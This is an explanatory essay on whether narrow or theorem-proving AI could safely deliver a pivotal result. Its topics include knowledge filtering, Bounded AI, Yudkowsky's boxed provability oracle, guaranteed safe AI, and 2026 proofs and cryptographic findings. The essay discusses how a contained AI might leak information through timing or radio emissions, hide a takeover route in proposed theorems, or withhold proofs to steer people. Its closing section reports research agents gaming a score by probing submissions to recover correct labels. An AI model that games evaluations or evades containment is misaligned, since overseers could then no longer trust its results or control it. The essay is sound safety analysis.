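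General models are behind the most famous recent results. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. Claude, which also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with a mathematician's guidance. The same month, OpenAI released a proof about how fast computers can multiply large grids of numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this proof belongs to a collection of machine-generated mathematics covering several other well-known problems. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited an earlier part of the work to an unnamed internal model, so outsiders cannot tell how specialised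 that model is.

The success of general models supports Yudkowsky less than it may appear to. Claude can do both mathematics and programming, but its makers trained it on both, so its abilities do not show that skill in one produces skill in the other. AlphaFold and AlphaProof show that a system can be highly skilled in one field without being skilled in others, but not whether this holds for harder work. In mathematics, general models have so far done most of the hardest work done by AI.

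### Taking one field out of a general model

If the strongest systems are general, developers might build one without the dangerous parts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce language models that know little about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped documents that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect words, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. On questions about related but harmless biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

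The filtered models' ignorance was fairly durable. Anyone who downloads a model can try to retrain it on the missing material, and the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens. Models whose makers had suppressed the knowledge after training could withstand less than a tenth as much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, although an attacker might struggle to collect suitable text. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information given to them, so an AI with a search engine might look up a fact it lacked and reason well with it.

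Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how precisely one field can be removed from a model's knowledge. They tried to remove medicine but keep biology, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They blocked learning from individual medical words and phrases rather than dropping whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with only about one-thirtieth when whole documents were dropped. The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little biology and nothing noticeable in other subjects. The method also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because any model that could produce a pivotal result would presumably be larger still.

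Filtering takes a separate, compute-intensive training run for every combination of fields. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoid this by adding small removable modules to a network. When the network trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the network learns from them only some of the time. Switching the module off removes much of the ability. The team built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and the results closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method used a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method that confined biology knowledge from Wikipedia to part of a network and damaged other knowledge less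 than filtering did.

A much larger test had a more modest result. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model built on one with 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during training. The company traced this to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. It removed both and kept ordinary programming. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and three attempts to turn each one into a working attack.

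*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of the new model trained with the security material solved 90.5%, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Removing the material therefore left about five-sixths of the improvement, or 48 of 57 points.

One possible reason is that Moonshot removed the material only after Kimi K3's earlier training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. The subject probably mattered too. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them cannot easily work it out. But a model that learns to write and repair complicated programs also learns how programs go wrong, which is much of what a hacker needs to know. It therefore seems hard to make a model good at programming but bad at hacking.

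O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but fails for broad tendencies, such as writing abusive text. If they are right, it will be harder to make a powerful AI passively safe this way. An AI that took over the world would need to plan, deceive people and recover from setbacks. These general skills appear in nearly every kind of text, and none of these experiments tried to remove them. The experiments also removed only one or a few fields from a model, whereas a narrow AI would have to lose almost everything except one field.

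### Bounded AI

A 2025 proposal called Bounded AI would make narrowness an engineering requirement. Its proposers treat each ability as a separate dimension instead of placing all abilities on a single scale. Some combinations of abilities would let an AI cause effects that nobody could limit or stop, while others would be enough to provide much of the benefit people hope to get from superintelligence. Bounded AI is meant to have the useful combinations without the dangerous ones. The proposers call this region the "Goldilocks zone" and conjecture that it exists.

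By their definition, a system is bounded if its specification is enough to show that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. The specification must cover how limited the system's effects are and whether people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its field. The limits must be stricter outside the field, because the system's makers control less of what happens there. The makers must also understand the field well enough to predict what could go wrong. The proposers therefore exclude alignment research as a whole, though they would allow parts of it that people can reliably check.

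They cite AlphaFold as an existing system that is very capable in one field and weak in others. They also suggest that a model for drug research need not learn about politics or society, which it would have to understand to manipulate people. They also point to strange gaps in the models of early 2025. For example, OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. Accidental gaps like this offer little protection, because the next model may not have them.

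One commenter objected that a bounded system, such as a safe oracle, would not stop other people from building unsafe AI, and argued that the system should therefore aim at a pivotal act. The proposers replied that people's choices depend partly on which kinds of AI are available and widely used, and that a good alternative might change those choices, though they did not claim this would be easy.

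Critics of earlier proposals for AI that serves only as a tool also argued that a capable enough system might have reason to become less like a tool, because acting independently helps with almost any goal. The proposers think that confining a system to one field reduces this danger but does not remove it. They also warn that a model's limits can disappear when someone builds it into a larger system, much as a search engine can supply facts that a filter removed.

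Like Stockfish, AlphaFold is safe but has not made advanced AI less dangerous. Even if the conjecture is right that large benefits are possible, a pivotal result must provide a particular benefit, which may require a more dangerous combination of abilities.

### The pull towards general systems

Even if a powerful bounded AI is possible, somebody has to want to build it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that tools without the full combination could transform medicine and science while people stayed in control. But he thinks companies are pursuing the full combination because it could replace workers entirely. A system that does a whole job is worth more than one that does only part of it. The world's economy produces about $100 trillion a year, so a company that automated even a modest share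 of the work would become very rich.

Aguirre wants governments to change these incentives. They would cap the computing power that AI systems can use and hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, while giving developers of more limited systems some protection from liability. This might make narrow AI profitable, but it requires political agreement, and a pivotal result was supposed to reduce the need for such agreement.

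Commercial demand also undermines Ngo's hope that an AI would lack long-term persistence because nobody had trained it to persist. Customers will pay for an assistant that keeps going, so developers train for it. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task together, and Maier describes a long internal run in which it made 167 attempts to get a simulated human body to walk.

Removable modules would let a company satisfy that demand and still sell narrower versions to customers it did not trust. This would help against misuse, but it would protect less against the AI itself, because the complete model would exist on the company's computers before anyone switched a module off.

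The best evidence that an AI can be safely narrow comes from tasks with a fixed kind of output and a reliable way to score it, such as predicting a protein's shape or writing a proof in Lean. Nobody has shown that an AI could remain safely narrow if it had to design a machine for the open world or understand how people behave. Yudkowsky expected skill at proving theorems to generalise to dangerous abilities more slowly than other skills, and thought that profitable tasks, and any that could save the world, would be much riskier. Formal mathematics is therefore the most favourable field in which to seek a pivotal result safely from a narrow AI.

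## Could proving a theorem be enough?

Another advantage of formal mathematics for using AI safely is that a computer can check a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. The provability oracle is an attempt to rely on this advantage alone. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the characters Alice and Bob arrive at it by adding restrictions, most of which Alice proposes in answer to an objection from Bob.

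### From an oracle to a single bit

Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its makers can give it that goal, and "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to state exactly. So Alice imagines putting the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link for sending answers. Bob doubts that people can foresee everything a much smarter system might try. For example, the electrical activity in the computer's chips affects the radio waves that leave the chamber. Alice then puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware.

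Bob next worries that the AI could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice offers to hide the existence of people from it, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She then limits the answer to a few bits. Bob points out that the AI could also send information by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the time of the answer.

Hardly any information can now get out, and Bob asks what anyone could do with so little. Alice replies that she would ask the AI which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. But an AI with bad goals could name the policy that served those goals or helped a later hostile AI, and nobody could tell.

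In Alice's final version, the AI no longer chooses what to say. People write down a mathematical statement in advance. The AI looks for a proof from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of modern mathematics, and sends any result to a checking program. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, and is then destroyed with thermite, a mixture that burns extremely hot. If the checker has no bugs, even an AI with terrible goals cannot make it output 1 for a statement that has no proof, but a 0 means only that the checker received no valid proof.

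Bob agrees that this system might work, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob calls this one more contribution among many. His more specific objection is that researchers at MIRI spend most of their time working out which theorems to aim for. They have almost never had an exact statement without knowing whether it was provable, and that uncertainty has never lasted more than about a week. If the oracle had been available from the beginning, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's research would be ahead by only a week or a month.

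Alice makes one last attempt and lets the AI suggest theorems, perhaps about how an AI could build successors that keep its goals. Bob is now very worried, because the AI would again be choosing what people read, and a framework for building AI is exactly where it might hide something that would let it take over.

A one-bit answer about whether a statement is provable can help only if people would act differently after a 1 than after a 0. They need an exact statement, real doubt about the answer, and a plan that depends on it. Most famous conjectures don't meet these conditions, because people who need them to be true already act as if they were.

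### A theorem that would buy rescue

When Ngo asked in 2021 whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, Yudkowsky did not rule it out. He said that if an AI could carry out a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else". He added that he would not know how to build even that AI safely.

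He then invented a case in which it would work, using the ABC Conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *r* be the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so *r* is 210, much larger than *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, *r* is only 6, so *c* is larger. The conjecture is that *c* is rarely much larger than *r*. More precisely, for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, *c* is greater than *r* raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

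Yudkowsky thought there would be a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof. Developers could then try to build a prover that relied on shallow patterns and search instead of a deep understanding of mathematics.

Unlike the provability oracle, the aliens say in advance which theorem they want proved, and they rescue humanity once they have the proof. Ngo hoped that a mathematical AI could help with alignment instead, but Yudkowsky denied that helping with alignment had much in common with proving the ABC Conjecture without thinking too deeply about it.

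### Recovering a whole answer from yes and no

A proposal written in reply to *AGI Ruin* is meant to get more than one bit out of an untrusted AI without giving it any choice about the content. It uses two ideas from the theory of computation.

NP is a class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. An example is "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 1,000?" The factor is the certificate, and checking it takes one division. An AI could search for the certificate and give it to a checker, which would report only that the certificate is valid. But if the AI finds nothing, people cannot tell whether the answer is "no".

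The other idea is an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier who makes random choices that the prover cannot see. For example, suppose a taster claims that two colas are different, but a doubter cannot taste any difference. The doubter secretly flips a coin to choose which cola to pour, then asks the taster which it is. A bluffing taster has a one in two chance of being right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So after enough correct answers, the doubter can be almost certain that the taster is telling the truth, even without being able to taste the difference.

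Random choices make this method surprisingly powerful. The class of problems that interactive proofs can settle, called IP, is equal to PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It includes perfect play in many generalised board games. It also includes the question that an NP certificate leaves open, whether *no* answer of a certain kind exists, so a verifier can confirm a "no" as well as a "yes".

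That is enough to recover a whole design, one bit at a time. Suppose people have written an exact specification, and the designs that meet it are 011, 101 and 110. They ask whether any valid design begins with 0. One does, so the first bit is 0. They ask whether any begins with 00. None does, so the second bit is 1. None begins with 010 either, so the third bit is 1 and the design is 011.

A 1,000-bit design takes 1,000 questions in the same way, although there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length. If people know only that the shortest valid design has at most 1,024 bits, they can find its length with ten more questions, each halving the remaining range. Each question has only one correct answer, and together the answers identify the first valid design in alphabetical order. This prevents the AI from choosing freely among a million valid designs, where it might pick the one with a hidden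 flaw. The procedure is slow, though. A thousand bits can hold about two lines of plain text, and a one-megabyte design would take eight million questions.

The AI can still decline to answer. It might withhold some proofs so that people ask different questions and end up with a plan it prefers. The proposal's author considers this a potentially fatal problem. People could stop using an AI that they suspected of withholding proofs, but they would have to judge which questions it should be able to answer. They could also choose all their questions in advance, but then they would already need to know most of the plan. It is also unclear how much extra computation the AI would need to prove its answers this way.

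### Who writes the specification?

Even with a perfectly cooperative AI, people would still have to write the specification. The proposal's author thinks the main obstacle is that the problems people want to solve lack mathematical definitions. Such an AI could clearly find proofs, design software to a specification, discover flaws in programs and break codes. These abilities would bring money and power, but the author doubts they would be pivotal by themselves. A design for molecular machines would be pivotal, but it is uncertain whether anybody could specify one.

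*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* lists 20 uses for a more helpful kind of oracle. The oracle takes a problem stated about as carefully as a school mathematics olympiad question, translates it into formal logic, proves the result and summarises the proof for people. Readers objected that translating the problem into logic is most of the difficulty, and three of the suggestions show why.

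One proposal on the list is to prove the Collatz conjecture. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Anyone can specify the problem exactly, but the benefit is remote. The list's author hopes that a proof would bring new mathematical methods, some of which might help with alignment. This is a common-pool argument. An oracle that revealed only one bit would not even reveal the methods.

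Another suggestion is a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". One reader thought this was the only one that looked like a real research plan, but warned that people would have to define the three words formally and would probably have to settle for definitions they didn't like. For example, a developer could define "harmless" as never printing any phrase on a fixed list. The proof might then be valid, but the chatbot could still do harm with other phrases.

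The most ambitious suggestion is to solve alignment. An AI would count as aligned if a simulation of all living people, with infinite time and resources to study the world the AI had created, would agree that it was aligned. This definition would be hard to make exact, because every living person would have to be written as a formula. Readers also objected that the AI might create a world that looks wonderful to anyone who inspects it but is terrible in ways they miss. Human memory is limited, so infinite time might not help, and people whose minds had been enlarged enough to notice the flaws might no longer share human values.

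People cannot specify the suggestion that would matter most to their survival, and the one they can specify would hardly affect it. A reader made the same point about a simpler alignment problem, getting an AI to produce diamond. People have worked for years on a formal statement of that problem, and an AI that could supply one would be much more than a theorem prover. The author replied that the list of 20 uses was meant only to refute the claim that provers would be no help at all, and guessed that two or three of the uses were practical. That is a reasonable defence of provers as research tools, but a pivotal result has to do much more than help with research.

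### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Arbital listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among events that would not be pivotal. The example was hypothetical then, but on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

The Riemann Hypothesis is about how closely the primes follow a simple pattern. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the number of primes up to *n* is close to what it would be if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. The hypothesis is that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of *n*. For example, the estimate for primes up to one million is about 78,630, and the actual number is 78,498. The error is about 130, while the square root of one million is 1,000.

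The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Volunteers confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Lean's main library. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

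The volunteers worked from an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. This is close to the checking stage of Alice's oracle. Nobody had to trust Claude, and the volunteers had good reason not to rely on a single checker. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean have allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws.

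People can be sure of the proof before they understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Rubinstein's explanation for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on 13 statements that it did not prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to explain the ideas in their own terms.

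Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus had a central estimate of 2035 only days earlier, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cautions that many forecasters on such sites rarely update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Claude had put the chance of success within a 40-day period at 0.05%.

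The theorem itself has almost no effect on humanity's survival, as Arbital had judged. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and had proved many results by assuming it was true. In October 2026, an AI had also proved a weaker version, which limits the error to roughly *n* to the power 7/8. Aaronson says this version already had most of the consequences for number theory. The proof does not make an unaligned AI easier to control, and it does not require developers to build anything differently.

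The other mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is a broader test of Alice's claim that advancing the whole subject would help. In early September Anthropic finished translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which drew little attention. On 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each of which, according to Häggström, solved a well-known and important problem. If a large stock of new theorems were enough to make advanced AI safer, the effect should have been noticeable in 2026. Instead, the debate that followed the announcement was about what such a capable AI might do next. Some of the theorems may still turn out to be useful, since people have had only weeks to study them.

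### What the proof reveals about AI

Yudkowsky reacted to the proof with alarm. This is consistent with Arbital's list, because a theorem can be harmless even when the ability to prove it is a sign of danger. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes AI research.

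He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce something that is. He also thinks the proof answers an earlier doubt, that AI might have been picking out famous problems that happened to be easy for it, since the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had named beforehand.

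Häggström, a mathematician, is also more concerned about AI research than about the future of mathematics. He thinks the two require many of the same abilities, and he expects that AI may be able to start improving itself within months. Some people responded to the proof by suggesting that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, accepted this but replied that far more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than everyone thought.

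It is plausible, but not certain, that success in mathematics would carry over to AI research. Lean can check a line of proof almost instantly and at little cost, so an AI can make millions of attempts. A developer may have to spend weeks and a great deal of money on a single run to learn whether a new training method works at full scale. Smaller experiments are cheaper, but they do not always predict the results of larger ones. People also contributed more to the proof than the headlines suggest. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas already present in a simplified setting, guided the work to the corresponding setting for the full problem, and says that Claude pulled far ahead only near the end.

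In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) agrees that powerful AI is probably close but does not think the proof makes disaster more likely. Snider argues that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the wider world, and that this order is fortunate. Claude worked for long periods without supervision and, as far as anyone knows, did not break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. An AI that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network and help people understand how AI systems work.

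The commenter Random Developer replies that this depends on how hard alignment is. If it is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. If it is much harder, or if no lasting form of alignment exists, the same AI would be extremely helpful for building more powerful AI but might still be far from solving alignment. Another commenter questions Snider's distinction between research and acting in the world, because an AI can do both without a robot body.

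Snider's evidence about Claude's behaviour is limited because Lean made cheating pointless. A false step would have failed the check, so an honest AI and one that merely wanted to pass would both have looked for a real proof. The proof therefore reveals little about how either would behave in work that nobody can check so thoroughly. The lack of a reported break-in is also weak evidence that the AI did nothing else worrying.

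Yudkowsky's remark about testing is also a problem for Snider's optimism. Developers can measure whether a new AI is better at mathematics or programming, but they have no comparable test for whether it would remain trustworthy once it was powerful enough to take over. The methods that produced the proof will therefore probably speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on alignment, except for the parts of alignment that people can turn into checkable problems.

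### When a mathematical result changes security

A theorem about primes doesn't change existing machines, but mathematics can have a more direct effect when those machines depend on a problem being hard, as encryption does. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

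*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing this privately with the government since the summer. They had not broken the encryption but believed they might be able to with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed.

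Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a few mathematical findings in this case led governments and companies to change their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned. As recently as June, an executive order had given US agencies until 2035 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

But these findings matter mainly as a threat. An attacker who learned how to use such a weakness could benefit at once, while defenders would have to replace systems all over the world. Even after that, messages that spies had already intercepted and stored would remain exposed. Finding the weaknesses early gives defenders valuable time, but it only protects people from a danger that the same mathematics makes possible. The new standards also rest on mathematical assumptions. Some of the standards use structures called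 lattices, and shortly before the announcement, Anthropic reported separate research that reduced its long-term confidence in one kind of lattice.

### What if P equals NP?

Aaronson calls the question of whether P equals NP the "Final Boss" of mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. If P equals NP, every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. After the Riemann proof, prediction-market odds that someone would settle the question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

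Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP. A proof would be a historic achievement, but it would only confirm what people who use encryption already assume. It would not show that today's codes are secure, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in the cases people use.

A proof that P equals NP might not change much either. Its effect would depend on how fast a method it led to. For a problem of size 1,000, a method that took *n*² steps would need a million, which a phone could do in less than a second. A method that took *n*¹⁰ steps would need 10³⁰, which would take a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second about 32,000 years. A method that took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would be almost as slow as trying all 10³⁰¹ possible designs of 1,000 bits.

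A fast, practical method would differ from every other theorem discussed so far. Random Developer describes it as "Game Over", because an AI with it could soon settle every mathematical problem that has a checkable proof, provided the proof was not impossibly long. The method would also remove the provability oracle's remaining weakness, because people could find the 1,000-bit design with an ordinary program. That program would be passively safe, since it has no goals and so no reason to withhold an answer.

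They would still need a specification, and the people who already have one would gain the most. A codebreaker can check whether a key unlocks a message, so nearly all modern encryption would fail, including the post-quantum standards. A hacker can check whether an attack on a program works. An AI developer can check how well a small program predicts a large body of data, and finding the best such program is close to the goal of AI training. The developer could therefore build much more powerful systems almost immediately, while someone trying to make those systems safe has no equivalent check.

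A single careful group might use the method well if it kept the method secret, but the method could be short enough to copy in seconds. The encryption findings are a discouraging precedent, since they stayed secret only from the summer until December. A practical proof that P equals NP could well be pivotal, but it would probably make humanity's survival less likely unless people had already learned how to specify a safe AI.

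## Could AI solve the alignment problem as a narrow task?

A method for aligning powerful AI is the most direct candidate for a pivotal result. A developer with such a method could build an AI strong enough to protect humanity and have good reason to trust it. But an AI would have to find the method while it was still too limited to do great harm, and people would have to recognise that the method was right.

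### Is alignment a narrow field?

In their 2021 exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered a pivotal act that Ngo described as "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky thought this would take an extremely well-aligned AI. The AI would have to write AI code and "model human psychology in tremendous detail", both of which he considered more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. An AI that understands how AI works could build a more powerful successor, and one that understands people in detail could manipulate them. He argued that if people could trust an AI with these subjects, they should use it for an easier pivotal act first.

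Ngo answered that alignment research means solving intellectual problems, which seemed safer than trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that everything an AI outputs has effects in the world, whatever its makers call the task. He expected the first alignment method that worked in practice to be about 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it did not need, and 2% letting it think about one dangerous subject without producing a plan that killed everyone. Ngo still thought people could build AI that helped with alignment before they built any that wanted to take over.

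AI systems now write and run code that trains other AI systems, without causing a catastrophe. But Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that could solve the whole problem, which none of today's systems can do. He also seems to have been right that the field is broad, since alignment researchers need to program, design experiments and judge how an AI will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

People could try to make the task safer by reducing it to a search for proofs, which a narrow AI can do. Or they could let general AI systems do the research and check the results.

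### Proving that a system is safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof that they are safe. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because a separate checker would reject a false proof. The checker can be very simple. One for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of code. This arrangement would give people a working program rather than the single bit they would get from the provability oracle.

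David Dalrymple and co-authors call the general approach guaranteed safe AI and divide it into three parts:

- a model of the world, which predicts what a system's actions would lead to
- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the model is correct

For example, suppose an AI designs a controller for a pump that fills a draining tank. In the model, the tank loses half its water each minute, the pump then raises the level by 30 centimetres, and unpredictable factors raise or lower it by up to 5 centimetres. The specification is that if the level starts at or below 80 centimetres, it must never pass 100. From 80, the next level is at most 40 + 30 + 5 = 75 centimetres, and from a lower start the maximum is lower still. The level therefore never passes 80, so the controller meets the specification.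 This short proof covers every minute the tank runs, which testing could not do.

Much of what people want from a powerful AI is harder to specify. A reader of Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* imagines a program that may use the internet but must never break anything there. The program might send ordinary requests that trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the software on every machine the program might contact, including unknown bugs. Requiring the program to affect nothing at all would be easy, but would make it useless. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a complex requirement, "don't drive humanity extinct", is harder still to specify, because it involves people and other living things as well as software.

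Today's most capable AI systems are also neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy for easy proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want AI to work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that did this for a network that had learned to add. The program produced Python code, and the team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has done the same for a large language model.

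### Proofs about the physical world

Dickson objects that a proof of this kind covers only the model, not the world. If leaves block the tank's drain, the water will overflow even though the proof is still valid. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the program would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or faulty transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

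Living things are much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to work only when given a proof of safety. Dickson thinks that precisely predicting a new virus's effects on people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. In 2024, Google scientists finished a map of one-millionth of a human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

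Dickson doubts that AGI would overcome these problems in time, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on them. Dickson also points out that a correct proof might describe a different machine from the one a buyer receives. Someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware to be sure the two matched, and AI companies are unlikely to agree to that.

Omohundro replied that people can design machines to be easy to verify, so they don't need to prove things about arbitrary machines. Another reader said that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Proving that a DNA machine cannot make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That goal is more realistic, but achieving it would not stop an AI that had designed a new pathogen.

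Omohundro also said the aim is to protect computers, codes and other infrastructure from attack by AI. When a reader objected that an unaligned AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. Omohundro's long-term designs would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. This would contain a dangerous AI without improving its goals, so it is more an alternative to alignment than a solution to it.

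### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, runs *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme to develop these methods. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

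ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems to use its tools, but it cancelled this part of its programme. According to Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models had improved faster than expected, and ARIA thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA therefore decided that specialised AI was not worth building even for a programme about proof, where it should have an advantage.

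In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan published in May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It continues to develop general tools for modelling and proof, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

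Ammann expects human attention to specifications and assumptions to be the scarce resource, since AI can increasingly do the rest. The mathematical results of 2026 support this view. A narrow AI could plausibly find the proofs needed for guaranteed safe AI, but nobody has shown that one could produce an accurate model of the world or a specification of human safety.

### Experiments with automated researchers

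The other approach is to have general AI systems do alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) on a small version of a central problem, how people could train an AI more capable than themselves. A model with 0.5 billion parameters stood in for the human teacher. A student model with 4 billion parameters had to learn to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using the teacher's unreliable answers.

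The team measured how much the student closed the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student could reach by training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, a student that scored 70% would have closed half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of it. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

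Some of the agents' success came from tricks the team had not predicted. Because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, they found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a mathematics version of the task, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it did not need the teacher.

The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and programming tasks, though another method failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The team suspects it applied the method badly.

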